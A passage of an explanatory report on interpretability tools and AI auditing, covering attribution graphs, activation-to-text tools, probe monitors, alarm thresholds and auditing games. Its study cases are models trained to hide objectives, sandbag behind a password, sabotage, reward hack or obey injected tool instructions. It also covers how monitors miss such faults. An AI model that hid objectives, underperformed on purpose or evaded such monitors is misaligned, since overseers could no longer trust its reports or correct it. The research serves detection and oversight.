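Features become more informative when researchers know how they affect each other. Two papers from March 2025, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, introduced circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes in responding to a single prompt. The researcher supplies the prompt and the output to explain, then:

1. replaces hard-to-read parts of the network with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take a layer's input and reproduce its output;
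2. runs the prompt and calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its strength multiplied by the weight between the two;
3. removes the weak links and draws the rest as a graph from the prompt to the output.

nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, goes further and also replaces the attention parts of GPT-2, an old and small language model. In the part that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, about 10 to 20 features are active for each token.

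Anthropic used an attribution graph to investigate a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the graph contained a feature for "ends in 91", already active while the model read the question, and another for "ends in 92" at the calculator's result. The first feature influenced the final answer more. The model had worked out the sum in advance and relied on its own answer instead of the calculator's.

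An attribution graph comes closer to describing a mechanism than a probe or a list of features does, but it describes causes only in the replacement network, on one prompt. A transcoder might produce the right output by a different route from the layer it replaces, so researchers have to suppress the feature in the original network and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts. The graphs also often fail to give a clear answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), one of the two papers that introduced them, Anthropic's researchers found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

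### Translating activations into text

Newer tools use a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle takes another model's activations and a question, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated such oracles in *Activation Oracles*. In Anthropic's example, the other model has learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identifies the word from that model's activations.

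Oracles can also give answers that don't come from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests publicly released oracles and finds that many answers are too vague to be proved wrong, and that pressing for detail produces confident, made-up answers. An oracle is trained largely to predict words near the activation, so it can work out the nearby text and paraphrase it. It can also guess from general knowledge, as any capable language model can. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changes the training data to discourage this, with modest improvements.

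Anthropic's natural language autoencoder needs no question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes h and writes a description, z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this. Nobody knows what an activation "really" encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

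The descriptions eventually accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but this doesn't guarantee that they are true. Two networks trained together could develop a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The start of training could also bias the descriptions, because both networks first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and some of those guesses could persist.

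Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture causes. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random change. The same method changed the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time. The odd-number result is fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

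The tool's output also includes made-up claims. For example, it might describe a passage as naming a particular Korean king when the passage is only about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more reliable. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read, and not for a claim such as that the model is planning to deceive its user, because there is no text to check it against.

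They call the verbalizer a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words, and the verbalizer might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. At best, it describes what a model represents at one moment, not the algorithm that produced that representation. It is also slow, since at about 500 tokens per description, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens of output.

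Simpler read-outs leave less room for made-up content. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer and returns single tokens. These tokens can show which concepts are present, but not how the model relates them.

### Two circuits for the same behaviour

More than one mechanistic explanation can pass a good test. For example, suppose a hallway light has two switches and is on when exactly one switch is on. A small network could control the light with four units, one of which detects "both on". The network adds the outputs of the other three, subtracts the output of the "both on" unit, and turns the light on if the total is at least 1.

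| Switch A | Switch B | Either on | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Total | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| off | on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | on |
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

One researcher finds the circuit "either on, minus both on", which gives the right answer for every position of the switches when the other two units are disabled. Another finds "only A on, plus only B on", which also works alone. Both circuits are real, but if the first researcher disabled "either on" and "both on", expecting the light to fail, it would still work because the second circuit would remain. Similarly, someone who disabled a circuit for concealing information in an AI agent could wrongly think the concealment had stopped.

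In this network, a computer could find every working circuit by trying all 16 subsets of the four units. Six of them work, including the two circuits above. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets, and a language model has vastly more, so researchers use shortcuts that can find a circuit without ruling out others. Better shortcuts may not fully solve this. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable in general, and that some remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so particular networks could be easier.

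*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, reports exhaustive searches of small networks trained on logical functions like the one for the light. The searches found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several possible interpretations of a single circuit. Statisticians would call the explanation not identifiable, meaning the evidence doesn't pick out one answer.

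Some explanations describe nothing the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If researchers test 10,000 unrelated signals and accept a 5% chance of error on each, they should expect about 500 false discoveries.

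Méloux and colleagues cite work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. This is unsurprising for probes, because a random network can still carry information about its input from one layer to the next. If deceptive messages contain different words from honest ones, a probe may be able to tell them apart in an untrained network.

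The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. An auditor who claimed to have found a deception circuit could start by running the same method on an untrained copy of the network. If this produced an equally convincing circuit, the original finding would be weak evidence of deception.

### How much of a network the tools explain

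Circuit tracing explains one response at a time. A full mechanistic model would describe the network's connections in a way that holds for every prompt, as a program's source code holds for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies why such a model is hard to build even when researchers know what the features mean. In the example of three concepts sharing two neurons, the directions for any two concepts are 120° apart, so they overlap by cos 120° = −0.5. A later part of the network that reads one concept therefore also picks up some of the other two, and a map of the connections shows substantial links between concepts that may be unrelated.

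A link between two features is called an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, many links went unused over millions of tokens because the two features never occurred together. Someone reading a map of these links couldn't tell from a link's size whether it mattered. Turner and colleagues chose a single-layer network so they could identify particular cases of interference.

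Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by its interpretability team, notes that most existing methods struggle with long reasoning and with agents that use tools. These methods were designed to study the calculation that produces one token, but an agent may write thousands of tokens, choosing each one partly at random, and every choice affects what follows. An investigator could trace the calculation behind an invoice agent's words "awaiting confirmation" and learn little about a decision the agent made 3,000 tokens earlier. The team also lists the problem of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, as happened with the light.

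Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He helped establish the idea of superposition but now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for it. In his view, neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs have mostly grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

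In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined.

If this working hypothesis holds up, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied weights instead of neurons, and found a reliable short description for 0.4% of those in Pythia-70m. Both findings could be right, because someone might know what most neurons respond to without knowing what most of the connections between them do.

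### Whether to aim for full understanding

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the strongest public case for the research programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued against deploying very powerful AI without understanding how it works, and said researchers were racing to understand models before they became too capable. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even if the model hid it. The goal was to use interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

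A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied to this line of thinking in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of work had produced little of practical use because large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and nobody should expect to compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study and control large-scale patterns of activation that represent concepts such as honesty, without tracing every circuit beneath them.

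The compression argument gives strong reason to doubt that a complete explanation of a network could be short enough for a person to read. It is weaker for narrow questions, such as why an agent keeps one supplier waiting, because their answers might be short. AI systems could also read and test explanations far too long for people, but a regulator would then have to trust those systems.

Google DeepMind's team set out to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed by the results, including its own. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more once it tried them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but when researchers already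 knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and steering (adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour) worked better.

The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it works. It thinks ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need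 to know what a model was representing when it did such things.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. However, Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team has therefore put its near-term effort into a method that describes what a model represents but leaves much of how the model works unexplained.

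This suits some regulatory questions better than others. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team says interpretability is weak at giving complete or precise explanations, and proposes using it to gather evidence about particular incidents rather than to prove that a model is safe. An investigator might be able to show that a feature for suspected fraud made the invoice agent delay one supplier's payments. But to certify that the agent treats every other supplier fairly, the investigator would have to rule out causes that nobody has yet found.

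## Does inside access find more than outside testing?

Part of Premise 2 is that an overseer can learn more from an agent's inner workings than from tests. Several groups have checked this by giving investigators different kinds of access to the same models and comparing what they found.

Inside access might help in two ways that are easy to confuse. It might take less computation, because a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, whereas a text monitor is a second language model that has to read everything the first one writes. It might also reveal something that the text does not. If one model gives a wrong answer by mistake and another gives the same wrong answer on purpose, only their activations could distinguish them. Saving computation is useful to anyone who runs agents, but an argument for replacing outside tests needs evidence that inside access reveals faults the tests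 would miss.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed.

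Training data is outside-the-box information, so the game is better evidence for giving auditors the developer's records than for giving them activations. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. The agent often fixated on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. However, Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new game.

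### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many models instead of one. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then discouraged confessions by training the models to imitate evasive answers, and for some versions they also penalised confessions.

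The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each of 13 set-ups (chat alone, or chat plus one of 12 tools) 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format (58.0%).
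- User sampling has the model write the user's next message (53.2%).
- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer (51.6%).

These tools helped only when another language model wrote many varied prompts for them, and did no better than chat when the investigator had to write its own. They also require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, so a regulator would need the developer's cooperation, but not access to the weights.

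The five white-box tools had mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and imitated evasive answers, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. On models that had learned from conversations, the white-box tools left the rate at about 34%, and on models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The tool that steers the model towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

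It may seem odd that an extra tool could make an investigator worse. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. They found three causes:

- The agent may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never called it.
- The tool may distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on them.
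- The agent may not work out what the evidence means. One hidden behaviour was to write code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

Inside access sometimes made a large difference. On one type of model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with either prefilling or text completion, neither of which requires inside access. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, while user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

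All of these behaviours were implanted by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually. The benchmark may therefore overstate how useful white-box tools are. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of these tools.

### Behaviours that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used stronger investigators and studied behaviours that arise in ordinary use. For example, they gave Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

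The researchers collected many such cases and turned them into a prediction test. An investigator reads the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers had already run each edit and kept those that changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. Some investigators saw only the text, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

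None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model studied, whether the investigators came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

Woodward's condition requires a mechanistic model to predict what happens after a change. The tools failed at this, and their output shows why. It usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

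Karvonen and colleagues did not let the investigators alter activations, because that would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding is therefore evidence only against reading activations, since they didn't test intervening on them. It also doesn't show that the tools would fail on a model that was hiding something. But for this kind of question, a regulator with black-box access can edit the prompt and run the model again.

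### Models that underperform on purpose

Outside testing can be enough when a model doesn't try to hide its faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to conceal it. An automated auditing agent generated and scored about 2,100 test conversations. Using the agent's reports and a selection of the transcripts, a human auditor distinguished all three saboteurs from two harmless models within the two-hour limit. The auditor could identify only one of the three from the agent's scores and summaries, and found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

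Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which a red team at UK AISI prepared five models and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The two sandbaggers were Cedar, a model with 70 billion weights that imitated one with 8 billion unless its input contained a secret password, and Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

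The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified only one model correctly, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It suspected all three harmless models, including a copy of its own trusted reference model, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look bigger.

Yet Cedar's probe scores had been clearly raised on many tests. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the password unlocked its full ability. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, so the probe scores are the best evidence in any of these comparisons that activations can reveal information that is missing from the text.

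The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives caused false alarms. The probe for Oak failed a basic check because its scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform. Maple, a harmless model, scored too high because the team had compared it with too small a sample of normal conversations.

In the next phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution restored its hidden ability, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared Maple but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two models out of five. It ran out of time to try retraining on the hacking challenges, where later analysis showed that the method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. But harmless models also improved with retraining, in one case by 10 points on a science test,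 so a rise alone does not prove sandbagging.

Casper and colleagues class retraining as white-box access, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify the sandbagging models, since retraining restored their full performance anyway.

In a summary, the AI Security Institute calls white-box methods "significantly more promising" than black-box ones. But the rules of the game favoured white-box methods, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box detection but not white-box detectors. A dishonest developer would not follow that rule. Taylor and colleagues also had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, which is too few to estimate how often either approach works.

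### How much the original computation adds

A model's activations represent the text it has read, so a probe may also succeed by detecting something any good reader could find in that text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of probes' success comes from the computation that produced the behaviour.

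They asked models whether the author of an online post was in the wrong, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompt included a hint about what the user thought. A monitor then had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers trained one monitor on the original computation and three others on altered versions of it:

- The paraphrased version expresses the same post in different words.
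- The serialised version keeps every word but puts the whole conversation into one user message.
- The system-prompted version keeps the words and the chat format but adds a note that this is a replay.

Every monitor had to judge the original run. The same model processed all versions of the conversation, which had the same meaning but produced different activations.

The table reports performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the hint changed the answer than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table also includes a simple baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative.

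| Model | Strength of preference | Paraphrased | Serialised | System-prompted | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The original computation always gave the best average, but its lead over the best altered version was never more than 0.014. With a lead of that size, the monitor would put about 14 more pairs of cases in the right order out of every thousand. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead was small enough to be chance. The pattern was similar in a second task, where a hidden instruction told a model to accept a proposed change to some code.

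The lead was larger in cases where paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint mattered. These made up about 13% to 17% of the test cases, depending on the model. Every monitor did worse on them, and the simple baseline's AUROC fell by as much as 0.275. A model's behaviour in these cases depends on details of wording, so knowing what the conversation means helps less in predicting it.

Oldfield and colleagues cite other evidence that activations often add little. In one study, tools that translate activations into words did no better on factual questions than readers given only the text. In another, probes predicted fairly well whether a model would answer a question correctly, even when given only the model's activations for a description of the question's nouns and named entities.

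There is also a theoretical limit to what activations can add. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model's weights and the text it has processed completely determine its activations, so someone with both, and enough computing power, could recover the activations. After an incident, an investigator can therefore replay an exact log through a copy of the model. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors trained on replayed computations did almost as well as monitors trained on live ones. But an outsider with only the text can't compute the activations, which is why Cedar could look like an honest weaker model.

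The experiment is limited because the models gave one-letter answers without written reasoning, and no one had trained them to hide anything. All the monitors used the model's activations in some form, so the 0.014 does not measure the difference between a probe and a text monitor.

### Probes as cheap monitors

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. At each token, it estimates how likely the conversation is to involve a cyberattack. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages from agents' work.

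The probe and a text monitor, Kimi K3, were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in that test.

With 64 users at once, running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. Running it on the same processor as the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A text monitor that reads every passage needs far more computation.

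This comparison doesn't show that the probe found anything that reading the text would miss. Its training and test labels came from language models that had read each passage and answered a long series of questions about it. The probe was trained on those labels, while Kimi K3 had to judge each passage in one attempt from general instructions. So the probe learned to reproduce, with less computation, what a slower reading had already found.

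Text monitors raised fewer false alarms in other tests. The probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with at most 0.09% for three text monitors at the same setting, though the monitors read whole sessions instead of following each token. On single requests about cyberattacks, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

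Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have developed similar probes. Anthropic's takes a weighted sum of the activations and averages it over recent tokens, while Google's and OpenAI's use small neural networks that can give more weight to some tokens than others. Alfano and colleagues note that probes have generally been less accurate than language-model classifiers, so developers often combine the two. The probe checks every conversation, and the slower classifier checks only those the probe flags. If the probe flags 5% of conversations, the classifier processes 95% fewer, but it can't catch a harmful conversation that the probe missed.

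A probe for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, may come closer to finding something that text doesn't reveal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction in the model's activations, found using simple examples of code. The direction also activates strongly on some internet text, including a passage about computers designed to be fast only in speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes catch some reward hacking that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss.

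That could mean that the evidence was only in the activations, or that the text monitor missed evidence in the text. Kimi K3 missed more than a quarter of the harmful passages in the Reflection AI test, though a slower reader had found all of those in the text. To show that a fault was hidden from readers, researchers would have to compare the probe with the best text monitor they could build, regardless of expense.

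### From a score to an alarm

A monitor produces scores, but an operator has to choose a threshold above which to act. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a useful threshold exists. Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 92% of harmless cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless cases catches no harmful ones.

Gao tested whether probes could predict that a small agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 harmful cases. Another probe, at a threshold meant to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% of harmless cases. Adding activations to the information in the text didn't improve detection in this test. In another test, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, adding activations raised the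 detection rate from 61% to 72% at the 5% false alarm setting.

Choosing a threshold also takes many harmless cases. If an operator sets it at the highest score in a sample of harmless cases, the sample must include at least 59 for the operator to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of new harmless cases will exceed it, by the calculation behind the 3/n bound. In a test of agents that use business software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to justify any threshold, even with a 10% limit.

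False alarms also accumulate over a long task, as they would across the couplings of Dumbrava's cybersecurity agent. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

For rare faults, even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. If a fault occurs in a share π of tasks, and the monitor catches a share d of faults and wrongly flags a share f of the other tasks, the share of alarms that are correct is

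πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Take a monitor that catches 90% of deceptions and wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks. In a million tasks, it would produce these alarms:

| Tasks with deception | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test, so most alarms from a reasonably good probe would be correct in those runs. A regulator worried about serious deception by a widely used agent is more likely to face a case like the one in the bottom row. If the million tasks were one day's work and a person spent five minutes on each alarm, finding nine deceptions would take about 830 hours of review a day, or roughly a hundred full-time staff.

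For half the alarms in the bottom row to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 honest tasks in a million. By the 3/n bound, the operator would need to run the monitor on about 330,000 honest tasks with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is that low.

Having a text monitor recheck each alarm would help. If it also caught 90% of deceptions and wrongly flagged 1% of honest tasks, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because an honest message about fraud could trigger both monitors.

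The same arithmetic applies to text monitors, but their alarms can be easier to check. A text monitor can quote the passage it flagged and give a reason, which a reviewer can compare with the transcript. A probe gives a score, and even if it also marks the tokens that raised the score, those tokens may look harmless. The blue team had this problem with Cedar, where the scores were right but the team could not confirm them from the transcripts.

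## Can a fault seen inside be corrected in time?

Premise 4 requires more than a probe that works and rarely raises a false alarm. People must also be able to use the warning to correct the fault without doing more damage than the fault would have done.

Ruddell's definition of governability requires both early detection and correction, so any combination of model and task falls into one of four cells:

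| | Correctable | Not correctable |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Governable: software can catch the error and correct it | Monitor only: software must block the action or a person must approve it |
| Not detectable | Steer blind: corrections work, but nothing shows when to apply them | Ungovernable: use another model, check its outputs externally, or don't let it act alone |

Ruddell puts Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in the "steer blind" cell. Corrections could work every time the model kept to the required answer format, but its wrong answers came without warning.

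An operator can sometimes stop an error after the model has committed to it. If an invoice agent decides on a wrong payment, the fixed program around it can still block the payment before it reaches the bank. Internal warnings matter most for errors that no outside check would catch.

### A warning 57 tokens early

Ruddell looks for warnings in the way a model's activations change as it writes. Think of the list of activations, h, as the position of a moving point. Its velocity, v, is the change in h from one step to the next, and its acceleration, a, is the change in v. The measure, which Ruddell calls trajectory tension, compares their lengths:

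ϱ = ‖a‖ / ‖v‖

If the point moves by (3, 0) and then by (3, 0) again, the acceleration is zero and so is ϱ. If it moves by (3, 0) and then by (0, 3), the acceleration is (−3, 3), which has a length of about 4.2, and ϱ is about 1.4. A high value therefore means a sharp change of course. (Ruddell provides the detailed formula only on request, so this shows the idea and not the exact calculation.)

In one test, the model has to start with 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps so far. The expected answer is 12 × 3 = 36. Ruddell then added a misleading definition that also counts reading the problem as a step, which changes the result to 12 × 4 = 48. Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, answered 48. Its trajectory tension rose sharply at token 37, and it committed to the answer at token 94. Generating the 57 tokens in between takes one to two seconds on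 a consumer graphics card, which is long enough for software to hold a tool call but too short for a person to review the answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct committed to 48 at token 10, with no earlier rise in tension.

Ruddell's follow-up (2026), *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window*, covers seven models. It adds up ϱ across a model's layers when the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer to 2 + 3 × 6, and divides this by the total when the prompt leads to the right answer. The ratio is 19.5 (1,609.5 / 82.6) for Phi-3-mini and 0.85 (163.8 / 192.4) for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights. Ruddell often quotes 0.68 for Llama, but that figure covers only some of the middle layers, and the corresponding figure for Phi-3-mini's most responsive layers is 55.3. Since Llama's ratio is below 1, a monitor that treated high ϱ as suspicious would tend to block its correct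 answers.

Only Phi-3-mini gave a usable warning, and only when it ran without the usual chat formatting and always chose the most likely next token. Adding the chat formatting reduced the ratio from 19.5 to 1.04 without changing the final answers. When the model chose its tokens with some randomness, as chatbots commonly do, Ruddell detected the signal in only 17 of 50 runs.

The measure gave no warning of factual errors in Ruddell's 72 tests, which ran nine prompts on each of eight model configurations. Some prompts contained a false premise, such as Hemingway's 1954 Pulitzer Prize (he won it in 1953), and others asked about things that don't exist, such as the crew of a 2025 mission to Mars. Ruddell argues that a model resists a wrong sum because it has learned the right rule, but has learned nothing that would make it resist an invented fact.

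### One author and one model

Ruddell is the sole author of both papers and the founder of SnailSafe.ai, which sells governance assessments based on this method. Each measurement in the second paper is a single run, and the positive result comes entirely from short arithmetic problems. Ruddell suggests that a standard could require a ratio above 5, but calls this threshold illustrative and says it hasn't been statistically validated. Ruddell got nearly the same results from Phi-3-mini on two different computers, but nobody else seems to have replicated them.

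The measure may also respond to something other than error. The prompts for right and wrong answers contain different text, so ϱ might rise because an instruction is strange. In the first test, the answer 48 actually follows from the definition the model received. A better test would compare right and wrong answers to the same prompt.

The 72 tests of factual error are also hard to interpret, because Ruddell did not systematically record the answers, and some models may have corrected the false premise instead of accepting it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found weak early signs of factual error. They trained probes on activations from just before a model began to answer a trivia question, and the probes predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B. Activations may therefore contain some warning that ϱ misses,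 but far too little for a reliable alarm. In the five largest of the seven models, the probability the model gave to its own words predicted errors better than the probe did, but that probability is available only once the model has started to answer.

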